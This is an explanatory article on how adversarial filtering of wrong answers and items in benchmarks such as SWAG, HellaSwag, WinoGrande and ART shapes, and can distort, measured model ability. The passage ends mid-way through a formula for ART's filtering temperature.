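# Adversarial filtering of wrong answers in reasoning benchmarks, and how it distorts measured ability

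## Background: multiple-choice reasoning tests and the cues in their wrong answers

Adversarial filtering is a method of building multiple-choice tests for language models. Test builders collect many possible wrong answers to each question, run a strong model on them, and keep the ones the model mistakes for the right answer. They do this because wrong answers written in bulk tend to differ from right answers in small ways, such as length or word choice, and a model can learn to spot these differences without understanding the question. Filtering removes many of these cues, but it also fits the test to one model's weaknesses, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

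A language model learns to predict words from large amounts of text. Researchers compare these models using benchmarks, which Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes as curated sets of questions and answers that give an objective measure of performance. In a multiple-choice benchmark, each question, or item, comes with a short list of answer options. The option that the benchmark counts as correct is the key, and the rest are distractors. A model's accuracy is the percentage of items on which it picks the key. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 40.0% used multiple choice in part and 18.5% used it exclusively.

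A model that guesses at random among *k* options has an expected accuracy of 1/*k*, which is 50% with two options and 25% with four. If a model knows the answer to a share *p* of the items and guesses blindly on the rest, its expected accuracy is *p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*. A score of 70% then corresponds to *p* = 60% on a four-option test but only 40% on a two-option test. Real models rarely behave exactly this way, since they can often rule out an option or lean towards one, but the formula shows why 70% on a two-option benchmark is a modest result. On tests with fixed answer categories, the usual floor is the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most frequent answer.

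### How distractors set the difficulty

*From Understanding to Generation* (Hangya, Küch and Gold, 2025) gives two sets of distractors for a trivia question asking which European country was the first to abolish capital punishment. The key is Norway. One set consists of "Chicago Bears", "Ballet" and "6", which are randomly picked answers to other questions. The other consists of Germany, Italy and Poland, which a language model proposed as plausible alternatives. With the random set, anyone who understands the words "European country" can find the key without knowing any legal history. The question and the key are the same in both versions, so the difference in difficulty comes entirely from the distractors.

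Test designers can also control how difficult the distractors are. *Difficulty-Controllable Cloze Question Distractor Generation* (2025) describes a system that writes easy and hard distractors for the same fill-in-the-blank question. GPT-4o and five adult learners of English ranked the distractors by difficulty.

A distractor that is hard for one model may not be hard for another. Hangya and colleagues checked how well multiple-choice scores tracked the same models' scores when they wrote their own answers. Across all eight models, the scores tracked about equally well with random and plausible distractors. Random distractors did better among the smallest models, and plausible ones did slightly better among the larger models. Hangya and colleagues conjecture that weak models make wild errors, so even an irrelevant option can mislead them, while better models make near misses, so testing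 them requires distractors that are nearly right. The small group had only three models, so this pattern is only suggestive.

### Abductive reasoning and the ART task

Abductive reasoning is inferring the best explanation for an observation. For example, a user who sees an error page in a browser might infer that the Wi-Fi is down. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave abduction its classic form: someone observes a surprising fact C; if A were true, C would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect that A is true. Unlike the conclusion of a valid deduction, this conclusion can be false even when every observation is correct, and new information can overturn it.

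*Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey by Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), splits abduction into two stages, generating possible explanations and then selecting the best one. Multiple-choice tests cover only the selection stage, because the test builders supply the candidates.

ART (short for "Abductive Reasoning in narrative Text") is such a test. *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduces it with a story about a woman called Jenny, who cleans her house and goes to work, leaving a window open a crack. When she comes home, the house is a mess. The most plausible explanation is that a thief broke in. Other explanations might not account for the mess, or might account for it but fit badly with what Jenny did that morning.

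Every ART item contains two observations, O₁ and O₂, where O₂ happens later, and two hypotheses about what happened in between. One hypothesis, h⁺, is the key, and the other, h⁻, is the distractor. The task is to choose the hypothesis with the higher probability given both observations, P(h | O₁, O₂). Chance accuracy is 50%. The observations are the first and last sentences of five-sentence stories from ROCStories, an existing collection, and crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) wrote the hypotheses.

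A solver should need both observations to choose the right answer. In another example from Bhagavatula and colleagues, Carl goes to a store desperate to find flour tortillas for a recipe, and later he leaves very frustrated. The wrong answer is that the cashier was rude, and the correct one is that the store had corn tortillas but no flour ones. If the solver knew only that a shopper left frustrated, a rude cashier would be the more likely cause. The lack of flour tortillas becomes the better explanation only when the solver connects Carl's frustration with what he came to buy.

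The distractor in an ART item only has to be *less* plausible than the key, so the key depends on a judgement of relative plausibility. The majority vote of a group of crowd workers agreed with the key on 91.4% of test items.

### The models, and two ways of testing them

Before 2018 the standard language model was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) used LSTMs to write the wrong answers for a four-option benchmark in which the solver picks what happens next in a video. ELMo, also from 2018, uses LSTM language models to give each word a numerical representation that depends on the sentence around it. Researchers fed these representations into other systems.

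OpenAI's first GPT and Google's BERT came out in 2018. Both use the Transformer, a network design suited to training on a very large scale. GPT learned by predicting the next word from the words before it, and BERT learned by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. Current models such as GPT-5.4 are far larger Transformers. People prompt them by typing a question or instruction, and the model writes a reply.

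Benchmark builders usually divide their items into a training set, a development set for tuning, and a test set for the final score. ART has 17,801 pairs of observations for training, 1,532 for development and 3,059 for testing. Researchers fine-tuned older models, such as BERT and the first GPT, on ART before testing them. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on the training set, with the correct answers supplied, so that its weights adapt to the task. Researchers can test newer models without fine-tuning. They either compute the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the text and take the most probable one, or prompt the model to name its choice.

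This difference greatly affects how well a model can exploit cues in the options. A fine-tuned model has been trained on thousands of labelled keys and distractors, so it can learn systematic differences between them if there are any. A prompted model has had no such training unless the benchmark leaked into its training data, but it has been trained on a much wider range of human and machine writing.

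For the same reason, scores from the two kinds of test are hard to compare directly. The best fine-tuned model in the original ART experiments reached 68.9%, while Salimi and colleagues got 87.2% from both GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 by prompting alone. Some of their experiments used only part of a test set, and they advise caution in comparing their results with others.

### Annotation artifacts

Concern about cues in the answer options grew out of work on a related task, natural language inference. The solver reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely false (contradiction). To build the largest early dataset, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), researchers showed crowd workers an image caption and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

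The workers fell into writing habits that often made the label predictable from the hypothesis alone. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier to predict the label without seeing the premise. If the task depended on comparing the two sentences, the classifier should have done little better than the majority baseline of 34.3%, but it scored 67.0%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied sources, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, against baselines of 35.4% and 35.2%.

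Unintended patterns like these are called annotation artifacts, and many are easy to understand. Workers who needed a true sentence made the premise vaguer, so words like "animal" and "outdoors" became cues for entailment. For a neutral sentence they added a detail or a purpose, which made neutral hypotheses longer. For a false sentence they used "nobody" or "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. The instructions may have prompted some of these habits. In their worked example, the premise described two dogs running through a field, and the entailed sentence was "There are animals outdoors."

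Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of check on ten datasets with a stronger neural classifier, which beat the majority baseline on six. The figures below are test-set accuracies, except those for MultiNLI, which are from a development set.

| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only (%) | Majority baseline (%) |
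|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers wrote them | 69.00 | 34.28 |
| MultiNLI | Crowd workers wrote them | 55.52 | 35.45 |
| SPR | Converted from another dataset | 86.57 | 65.44 |
| SciTail | Science questions and answers | 66.56 | 60.04 |
| JOCI | Generated automatically | 62.61 | 57.26 |
| FN+ | Converted from another dataset | 61.11 | 57.48 |
| ADD-1 | Edited from the premises | 85.27 | 85.27 |
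| SICK | Edited by rule from existing sentences | 56.87 | 56.87 |
| DPR | Converted from another dataset | 49.95 | 49.95 |
| MPE | Simplified image captions | 42.40 | 42.40 |

The classifier's largest gains relative to the baseline are on the two datasets for which people wrote hypotheses to order. It doubled the baseline on SNLI and beat it by more than half on MultiNLI. It also beat the baseline by about a third on SPR, so automatic conversion does not prevent such cues. *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* (Tsuchiya, 2018) independently reached the same conclusion about SNLI with a statistical test. A similar problem had appeared in the Story Cloze task, which, like ART, draws on ROCStories and asks the solver to pick the right ending for a four-sentence story. In 2017, a team set the best score at the time with a classifier that looked at the writing style of the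 endings and ignored the story.

A model that scores above the baseline may not be cheating on every item it gets right. Poliak and colleagues allow that it may judge a hypothesis from background knowledge of the world, which is at least part of understanding language. But word counts suggest that much of the signal in SNLI is cruder. For a word *w* and a label *l*, they compute the share of hypotheses containing *w* that carry the label *l*. Proebsting and Poliak later analysed a portion of SNLI in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) and found that 93% of the hypotheses containing "Nobody" were labelled contradiction.

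Proebsting and Poliak also gave three language models the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received, and the models' hypotheses contained stronger cues. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96% on the machine-written data, compared with 72% on the human-written original. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, mostly to contradict a premise about some other activity.

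Artifacts had also inflated the scores of the leading systems. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into items that their classifier got right without seeing the premise and items it got wrong. The best of three models given both sentences scored 86.5% overall, but 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second.

Deleting the easy items can create new cues. If a builder removes every contradiction that contains "no", then "no" becomes a sign that the answer is something other than contradiction. Writing rules against known cues also has limited effect, because the artifacts were varied and even the most telling words were not very frequent. Gururangan and colleagues suggested, among other things, running baseline or adversarial systems during data collection to flag suspicious examples. Zellers and colleagues automated a similar idea for SWAG later that year, and the builders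 of ART, citing the 2018 studies, adopted a version of it.

### Construct validity and the two errors

People use a model's score on ART to judge how well the model reasons about explanations. The score is evidence of that only if the test has construct validity, which Bean and colleagues define as the degree to which a benchmark score supports claims about the phenomenon it is meant to measure. Only 53.4% of the articles in their review offered any evidence of construct validity.

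The concept comes from psychological testing. Messick's 1995 article *Validity of Psychological Assessment* argues that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself, so the same test can support a sound conclusion about some test-takers and a false one about others. Messick distinguishes two ways irrelevant features of a test distort scores. Needlessly difficult prose in a science exam makes poor readers' scores too low for their knowledge of science, while accidental clues in an exam's wording make scores too high for test-takers who notice them.

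A model's score on a filtered benchmark can be too low because the builders picked items to fool that model, or one that makes similar mistakes. It can also be too high because the model exploits cues that remain in the options. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (Trichelair, Emami and colleagues, 2018) found that a fine-tuned BERT chose the right ending in SWAG 70.0% of the time without seeing the context, against 80.9% with it, which suggests that cues can survive filtering. One model's score can be too low and another's too high on the same test, so a ten-point gap between two models may reflect a difference in reasoning, or only a difference in how filtering affected their scores.

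## How a filter model selects wrong answers or removes items

Adversarial filtering takes two main forms, both of which use a filter model whose mistakes decide what stays in the benchmark. Some builders keep every question and replace its wrong answers until the filter model can no longer distinguish them from the correct one. Zellers and colleagues introduced this method with SWAG in 2018. Other builders leave the answer options unchanged and delete the questions that the filter model answers easily. The best-known deletion method, AFLite, followed in 2019.

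### What the builder has to decide

Swapping needs a candidate pool, which is a set of possible wrong answers for each question. Having people write them is expensive and risks the artifacts found in SNLI. A language model can cheaply write a thousand per question, giving the filter many to choose from. But machine text has its own patterns, which may favour the model that wrote it. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) therefore advises against generating wrong answers with a model from a family that the builder intends to evaluate.

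The right answers to other questions are another source, which *PerCoR* (2025) uses to avoid the biases of generated text. *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018) describes an early version, for a four-option test about images from films. For question *i* and the answer to question *j*, the method computes a weight:

W(i, j) = log P_rel(qᵢ, rⱼ) + λ log(1 − P_sim(rᵢ, rⱼ))

Here P_rel is one model's estimate that the borrowed answer rⱼ is relevant to the question qᵢ. P_sim is another model's estimate that rⱼ means the same as the key rᵢ, and λ sets the balance between the two. A good distractor is relevant to the question but not also correct. A matching algorithm assigns each question one borrowed answer to maximize the total weight, and further rounds supply the other two distractors. Every answer serves once as a key and three times as a distractor, so its wording alone reveals little about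 whether it is correct. A BERT model fine-tuned on the answers without the questions or images scored 27.7%, where chance is 25%.

A strong filter model catches more than the crude cues a weak one finds, but it takes more compute to retrain and is more likely to resemble the models that people will later test.

The builder also needs rules for how to replace distractors and when to stop. Always choosing the candidate that the filter scores highest would give the hardest test, but it would also tend to select answers that are correct. Most builders stop when the filter's accuracy levels off, ideally near chance, or when no item exceeds a set threshold.

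People then have to check the result, because a distractor that is wrong in a way the filter misses gets the same score as one that is a perfectly good answer.

### The SWAG algorithm

A SWAG item starts from two consecutive captions of a video. The solver reads the first caption and the subject of the second, then chooses how the second ends. The correct answer is normally the real caption's ending. In one item, a woman on stage takes a seat at the piano, and the correct answer is that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys.

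To generate wrong endings, Zellers and colleagues trained an LSTM on books and then on video captions. They trained five copies on different parts of the data so that no copy was trained on the real endings of the captions it completed. They avoided beam search, which looks for highly probable text, because its output is too predictable and so is easy to tell from human writing. They generated 1,023 different endings for each context.

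Their aim was a dataset that is *adversarial* for a given model *f*, meaning that *f* fails to generalise on it even when the test items come from the same distribution as the training items. They define this by leaving out one example at a time. For a dataset D of N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), with loss L and model parameters θ:

I(D, f) = (1/N) Σᵢ L(f with parameters θᵢ*, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)})

θᵢ* = the θ that minimises L(f with parameters θ, D without (xᵢ, yᵢ))

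The dataset is adversarial for *f* if I is high, meaning that what *f* learns from the other examples helps little with the one left out. The definition depends on *f*, so a dataset can be adversarial for one model and easy for another.

Finding the best set of distractors directly would mean searching over all contexts at once, so the algorithm works towards it in rounds:

1. Assign nine of the 1,023 endings to each context.
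2. Split the contexts at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing.
3. Train the filter model on the 80% to tell real endings from generated ones.
4. In the other 20%, compute the margin of each assigned distractor, which is the filter's score for the key minus its score for the distractor. A positive margin marks the distractor as easy.
5. Replace two easy distractors per context with unused endings from the same pool that get higher scores.
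6. Make a new random split and repeat until the filter's accuracy stops falling.

Suppose the filter gives the correct ending a score of 2.0 and three wrong endings scores of 0.3, 1.1 and 2.4. The correct ending's margins over them are 1.7, 0.9 and −0.4. The algorithm drops the first two wrong endings and might replace them with endings that score 2.2 and 2.6. It keeps the third because the filter already scores it above the correct ending. Zellers and colleagues describe the replacements as endings that the filter misclassifies, but their pseudocode only requires a replacement to score higher than the ending it replaces.

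The repeated splits ensure that the filter never scores an item it has just trained on. They also make the process slow, because a context comes up for revision only once in five rounds on average, and replacing all nine of its distractors takes at least five revisions. The new distractors also introduce new patterns that the filter can learn in the next round.

SWAG's filter combined four small models, whose outputs fed into a single classifier:

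- a simple neural network that used the lengths of the context and ending, along with their perplexity (a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text);
- a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, applied to the second sentence;
- a convolutional network that looked for telling phrases of two to five words;
- an LSTM that saw only the 100 most common words and replaced every other word with its part of speech.

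All four models use stylistic features, which should have no bearing on what happens next in a video. Zellers and colleagues chose not to filter out events that are odd in any context, such as riding a horse using a hose. The combined filter's accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. To save computing time, the team used only the perplexity-based network for the first 100 rounds, and the full ensemble's accuracy dropped substantially only after the other three models joined the filtering. Distractors that fooled one of these small models therefore still contained cues that the others could use.

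Crowd workers made the final selection. Each worker saw the real ending and five of the filtered ones, rated each as likely, unlikely or gibberish, and picked the best and second best. In 73.7% of cases, the worker picked the real ending as best or second best, and it became the correct answer. The distractors came from the generated endings that the worker had neither picked as best nor rated as gibberish. Workers rated a third of the generated endings as likely, so the filter had let through many reasonable ones.

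After a trial on 1,000 items, one worker checked each remaining item. The dataset of about 113,000 questions cost $23,000. On a sample of 100 questions, the majority vote of five workers was right 88% of the time. The best model, which used ELMo, reached 59.2% accuracy.

### Why SWAG fell to BERT

BERT soon scored above 86% on SWAG. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated how a model trained on books and Wikipedia could do so well on video captions. BERT needed only 64 training examples to beat an ELMo model trained on the whole training set, but more than 16,000 to approach human accuracy. Scrambling the words within each ending lowered its accuracy by less than ten points. They concluded that during fine-tuning BERT was mostly learning how word choice differs between human-written and machine-written endings.

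The problem could have come from the filter, which used only stylistic features, or from the LSTM that wrote the candidates. To separate the two, the team ran the filtering again on captions from ActivityNet, one of SWAG's two sources, with BERT-Large (the larger standard version of BERT) as the filter. BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75% on candidates from SWAG's LSTM, but it fell below 30%, close to chance, on candidates from a fine-tuned GPT.

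A better filter therefore could not have kept SWAG hard for BERT, because filtering can only choose among the candidates it has, and nearly all the LSTM's endings differed from human writing in ways BERT could detect. Even a large pool may hold too few usable candidates. A four-option item needs three distractors. If the filter misclassifies 1% of candidates as human-written, a pool of 1,023 holds about ten usable ones, but at 0.1% it holds about one. Finding them is harder in practice because the filter retrains every round and can learn what the surviving distractors have in common.

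The 75% and 86% figures are not directly comparable, because the rerun used only part of SWAG's source material and had no human check. The two generators can be compared more directly, because the filter and source captions were the same for both.

### HellaSwag

The same team then built a replacement, HellaSwag, using GPT to write the candidates and BERT-Large to filter them. In every round, the team restarted the filter from its pretrained weights and chose some training settings at random. If the filter failed to learn anything in a round, the team made no swaps, since its mistakes would have been meaningless.

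Besides ActivityNet captions, HellaSwag uses how-to articles from WikiHow, where the solver chooses how a passage continues. These articles let Zellers and colleagues vary the length of the endings. Before filtering, BERT picked out the human-written ending 70–90% of the time. Filtering reduced this to about 35% for one-sentence endings, 40% for two sentences and 50% for three. Longer endings gave GPT more chances to make a mistake that BERT could detect.

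Mistakes in the generated text also help people spot wrong endings, which is why the team used two-sentence endings rather than one-sentence ones. They call the target a "Goldilocks zone", where people find the generated text ridiculous but the best models cannot reliably spot it. On items that had not yet been checked by humans, people chose the right WikiHow ending 93.5% of the time, compared with 41.1% for BERT. The ActivityNet endings were much shorter, averaging 13 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 41. BERT scored 25.5% on these, but people scored only 60%, so many of the wrong endings that fooled BERT must have fooled people too.

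Several rounds of human checking fixed much of this. Workers saw the real ending alongside five filtered wrong ones. After each round, the team kept the three wrong endings workers liked least and added two new ones. They also weighted workers' votes by past performance. They then kept only the 25,000 ActivityNet contexts and 45,000 WikiHow contexts on which workers were most likely to choose the real ending. Human accuracy on ActivityNet rose from 60% to 94%, partly because the wrong endings were better and partly because the team discarded contexts on which people disagreed.

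BERT's accuracy also rose, to 51.7% on the final ActivityNet test items, although longer fine-tuning may explain part of the increase. The human check had removed some of the difficulty the filter had added, which was appropriate if the removed distractors were acceptable answers. Over the whole benchmark, people scored 95.6% and BERT-Large scored 47.3%.

### The case for benchmarks that evolve

Zellers and colleagues used the two benchmarks to distinguish between solving a dataset and solving a task. BERT was close to human accuracy on SWAG, but a BERT-Large trained on SWAG scored 34.6% on HellaSwag, which asks the same kind of question, and only 28% on the WikiHow part. If BERT's accuracy on SWAG had reflected a general ability to judge what happens next, much of it should have carried over to HellaSwag.

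*HellaSwag* argues that a fixed benchmark becomes less informative as models improve, because stronger models find artifacts that its builders had no means of detecting. It proposes that once models solve the dataset, researchers should collect another in the same format, using the best available generator to write the wrong answers and the best available classifier to filter them. By this standard, the underlying task is solved only when researchers can no longer repeat this cycle. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) also calls for datasets that evolve with the state of the art.

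The alternative was to wait for larger models to solve the fixed benchmark. Zellers and colleagues extrapolated from the models of the day that, without improvements in algorithms or hardware, reaching human-level accuracy on HellaSwag would take 10⁹ GPU-hours of pretraining, or more than 100,000 years on a single GPU. They also thought a future model might succeed only by finding new spurious patterns, in which case models would again fall short of human accuracy on a rebuilt benchmark.

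They said the proposal requires source material complex enough that generators often make mistakes, yet simple enough that classifiers often miss them. Such material becomes harder to find as generators improve.

Their distinction between dataset and task has held up better than their extrapolation, which applied only if methods stood still. *Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists GPT-4 at 95.3% on HellaSwag, about level with people. The field also did not retire the benchmark as expected. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) notes that it remains one of the most popular defaults, even though a Gemini 2.5 Flash annotation found utterly implausible wrong options in 85.1% of its validation items.

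Rebuilding also has a drawback missing from the argument. If each version consists of whatever the latest models get wrong, its scores start low by design, and comparing scores across versions can't show progress. "The cycle has become impossible" is also an ambiguous stopping point. The cycle could stop because models have mastered the task, or because generators now write endings so sensible that people no longer agree on which is wrong.

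### Deleting items with AFLite

AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", removes items from a finished dataset, so it needs no candidate pool. Sakaguchi and colleagues developed it for WinoGrande. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) supplied the theory and tested the method more widely. The paper lists three problems with swapping, all of which AFLite avoids: the builder must find a way to produce alternatives for every item, a classifier may learn to tell the generated options from the human ones, and retraining a large model every round takes a lot of computation.

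It starts by fine-tuning a language model on a small sample of the data, which the builder then discards. The model converts every remaining item into a list of numbers, called an embedding or representation, which stays fixed from then on. Each round trains many simple linear classifiers on random subsets of these representations and has them predict the keys of the items they did not train on. An item's *predictability score* is the share of those predictions that are correct:

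score(i) = correct predictions for item i / all predictions for item i

For WinoGrande, each round used 64 classifiers, each trained on 10,000 items. The dataset started with about 47,000 items, so in the first round each item was outside the training subset of roughly 50 classifiers. If 45 of those 50 predict an item's answer correctly, its score is 45/50 = 0.90, which is above the threshold of 0.75, so it is a candidate for deletion. An item with 37 correct predictions scores 0.74 and stays in the dataset for that round.

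AFLite deletes up to 500 items a round, highest scores first, then trains new classifiers on what remains. An item that scored 0.90 may score lower once similar items are gone. The process ends when fewer than 500 items reach the 0.75 threshold, or when too few are left to train on. Scores become coarser as items are removed. With about 12,000 left, each item gets only about 12 predictions per round, so nine correct predictions are enough to reach the threshold.

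Le Bras and colleagues define the *representation bias* of a dataset as the accuracy that a chosen family of classifiers can be expected to reach on held-out items using only the representations. The ideal filter would find the subset, of at least a given size, with the lowest representation bias, but there are far too many subsets to search. The procedure approximates this by deleting the items with the highest predictability scores. This greedy shortcut is sensible because the bias equals the average of the items' predictability scores when the held-out sets are all the same size and equally likely, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best subset.

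"Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases" first tested AFLite on artificial data with a planted shortcut. The points lay in concentric circles, which a straight line cannot separate, and 75% of them carried extra features that gave the answer away to a linear classifier. On the version with the widest gap between circles, AFLite cut the linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%, while a more flexible classifier that could learn the circles fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%. This is good evidence that the method works when the shortcut is simple and the real task is complicated. A real benchmark may also contain questions that are easy for legitimate reasons, and AFLite cannot distinguish these from questions that are easy because of a shortcut.

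### WinoGrande

WinoGrande follows the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 expert-written puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. In the standard example, a trophy does not fit into a suitcase because it is too large, and the solver must say what "it" refers to. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. By 2019, language models scored around 90% on a version of the challenge.

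The options in such a puzzle are two things already named in the sentence, so a filter can't swap in other wrong answers. Sakaguchi and colleagues had crowd workers write 77,000 questions in pairs like the one about the trophy, each built around a word from a randomly assigned WikiHow article to keep the topics varied. Three other workers answered each question, and the team kept the roughly 53,000 for which a majority chose the correct answer, the answer was unambiguous, and the words near the pronoun didn't give it away. They used 6,000 of these to fine-tune RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, and ran AFLite on the other 47,000 or so, which removed all but 12,282.

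Some of the deleted questions could be answered by matching the sentiment of words. In one, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because he finds "them" exciting, and a solver can pick the balls by matching the positive word "exciting" to the thing the monkey loves. A filter based on single-word statistics had missed this pattern. It is debatable whether the pattern is an artifact, since knowing that people and monkeys play with what excites them is common sense.

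To show that AFLite had worked, Sakaguchi and colleagues measured the distance (KL divergence) in RoBERTa's representations between items with one of the two possible answers and items with the other. AFLite reduced this distance from 2.53 to 0.12, while deleting items at random barely changed it. A large drop was to be expected, however, because AFLite had used the same representations to decide which items to delete.

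On the filtered test set, people scored 94.0% and RoBERTa scored 79.1%. RoBERTa reached that score only when trained on a set of 40,938 questions that included those AFLite had rejected. It did no better than chance when trained on the 9,248 filtered training questions alone, but scored 74.7% when trained on 10,234 questions from the larger set. Training on the rejected questions therefore helped RoBERTa answer the questions that survived. This would not be expected if the rejected questions contained only artifacts and filtering had removed those artifacts from the test set.

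Deletion also damaged the paired design of the original puzzles. In a complete pair, each option is right once, so a model gains nothing by preferring one of them. AFLite can break this balance by deleting one question and keeping its twin. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that about a third of the surviving questions have no twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the share at slightly more than half and adds that many of the questions are not true Winograd schemas. It also reports that one system scored 91.2%, but argues that this involved little progress in commonsense reasoning. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists GPT-4 at 87.5%.

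### Evidence from models trained on filtered data

If AFLite removes artifacts, a model trained on the filtered data should do better on test sets that lack them. Le Bras and colleagues tested this by training RoBERTa on all 550,000 SNLI examples, on 182,000 that AFLite kept, and on 182,000 chosen at random. They tested each version, without further training, on other inference datasets. One of these, HANS, contains sentence pairs that share many words or phrases although one does not entail the other. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

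| Test | All of SNLI | Random 182,000 | AFLite 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, shared words | 88.4 | 56.6 | 94.1 |
| HANS, shared word sequence | 28.2 | 19.6 | 46.3 |
| HANS, shared grammatical unit | 21.7 | 13.8 | 38.5 |
| World and commonsense knowledge | 51.8 | 56.4 | 53.9 |
| Stress test, competence | 77.9 | 68.4 | 79.1 |
| Stress test, typos | 79.8 | 78.6 | 79.5 |

The gains on HANS are large, but results there varied a lot between training runs. Elsewhere the filtered data made little difference, and the random subset did best on the knowledge questions. On Adversarial NLI, which people wrote in three rounds to defeat existing models, pretraining on the filtered data raised scores by 6.6, 0.8 and 2.7 points on the three rounds after further fine-tuning.

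The benefit was smaller for images. A classifier trained on a filtered 40% of ImageNet, a large photo collection, scored 10.4% on a set of difficult pictures, compared with 8.5% for a random 40% and 20.6% for the full collection. The images kept by filtering were more useful than a random selection, but they did not make up for the loss of the other 60%.

AFLite seems to remove some examples that teach models bad habits, especially relying on overlapping words. But this evidence is about training data, and does not show that a filtered *test set* measures reasoning more accurately, because filtering can remove legitimately easy questions along with the artifacts.

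The SNLI scores suggest that both happened. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6% with stricter filtering, which left 92,000 training examples. A random subset of the same size gave 88.3%, so the smaller training set explains little of the drop. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may remove genuinely easy examples. One deleted item pairs a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand with the hypothesis that a man smiles, which is an easy inference. One item that stayed pairs an older gentleman speaking at a podium with the hypothesis that a man is giving a speech. SNLI labels this neutral, but a reader could reasonably call it entailment.

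### Filtering in recent benchmarks

Benchmark builders now often use a panel of existing language models instead of a purpose-built filter. *ExAct* (2025), a five-option benchmark about expert commentary on videos, shows the options to several text-only models without the video and deletes the item if more than 20% of them pick the correct answer. This rule is strict because 20% is the chance rate. If ten models guessed at random, more than two would pick the correct answer about 32% of the time, so the rule would delete almost a third of items whose text contains no clues to the answer.

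*SUREON* (Perez, Rau and colleagues, 2026) combines deletion with swapping in a benchmark of questions about surgical videos. Three language models from different families write the distractors, using real answers as examples of style, and the builders mix the results so that no single model's style gives away the wrong options. A panel of models, some off-the-shelf and others fine-tuned on the benchmark's own text, then tries to answer without the video. Each model answers several times, and the builders discard items that it consistently gets right, since a single correct answer may be luck.

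The builders then test a stronger fine-tuned guesser on the test items. For each item, they draw new sets of distractors from the pool until the guesser fails, and they drop the item if the guesser succeeds on every set. Six surgeons checked the remaining items, and the final benchmark has 340 questions.

Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 31.8% of the scored questions correctly without the video, about twice the chance rate of 14.6%. With the video, it answered 52.2% correctly. When it couldn't see the video, it may have answered some questions by using surgical knowledge to rule out unlikely answers, and others by using cues that the guessers missed.

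## How ART chose its hypotheses, and what its own results show

Bhagavatula and colleagues adapted the swapping method from SWAG to build ART, but people wrote all the candidates, and the filter could replace the right answer as well as the wrong one. They ran the filtering twice, once with BERT as the filter model and once with GPT, and tested both models on both versions. Their results show how much a score on ART depends on the choice of filter.

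### Writing the hypotheses

ART's observations came from ROCStories. In the first task, crowd workers saw two observations and wrote a middle sentence to explain how one led to the other. The sentence had to be shorter than ten words and simple enough for a child, with names instead of pronouns where possible. Five workers did this for each pair of observations.

In the second task, workers saw the complete story and edited the middle sentence until the story became unlikely or inconsistent. They could change up to five words according to the paper's main text, but add or remove at most four according to its appendix. The new sentence had to be grammatical and stay on topic. For example, in a story about doctors, a worker could introduce a diagnosis but not aliens. Three workers edited each sentence and confirmed that the original made a plausible story.

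Editing was a sensible response to the artifacts in SNLI, whose workers had written false sentences from scratch, because an edited distractor keeps most of the words and style of a plausible hypothesis. Plausible and implausible hypotheses also have nearly the same average length in the training set, at 8.34 and 8.28 words respectively.

The workers wrote 72,046 plausible and 166,820 implausible hypotheses for the training set, or about four and nine for each pair of observations. The filter can therefore choose from roughly 38 combinations of one plausible and one implausible hypothesis for each pair of observations.

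Only the development and test sets are filtered, with one pair of hypotheses per story. The training set keeps all the hypotheses, so a fine-tuned model learns from unfiltered pairs and is tested on filtered ones. If the workers' edits usually left some trace, the model could learn to rely on it, but the filter would have favoured test pairs in which the trace was missing or pointed to the wrong answer.

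### Filtering both sides of the pair

Bhagavatula and colleagues call their algorithm Dual Adversarial Filtering. For the released version of ART, the filter model was BERT-Large, which took both observations and a hypothesis as input. The algorithm starts with one pair of hypotheses per story and runs for 50 rounds. As in SWAG, each round trains the filter on a random part of the data and computes the margins of the pairs in the rest. The algorithm keeps pairs with negative margins, because the filter already gets them wrong, and replaces each of the others with probability *t*. The new pair can combine any plausible and any implausible hypothesis from that story's pools, as long as its margin is smaller.

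The probability *t* is called the temperature. It falls over time, so that later rounds change fewer pairs and the dataset settles down. In round *i* of *n*, counting from zero, it is:

tᵢ = t_e + (t_s − t_e) / (1 + e^(0.3(i − 3n/4)))

ART's builders set the starting value t_s to 1.0, the final value t_e to 0.2 and *n* to 50, which gives:

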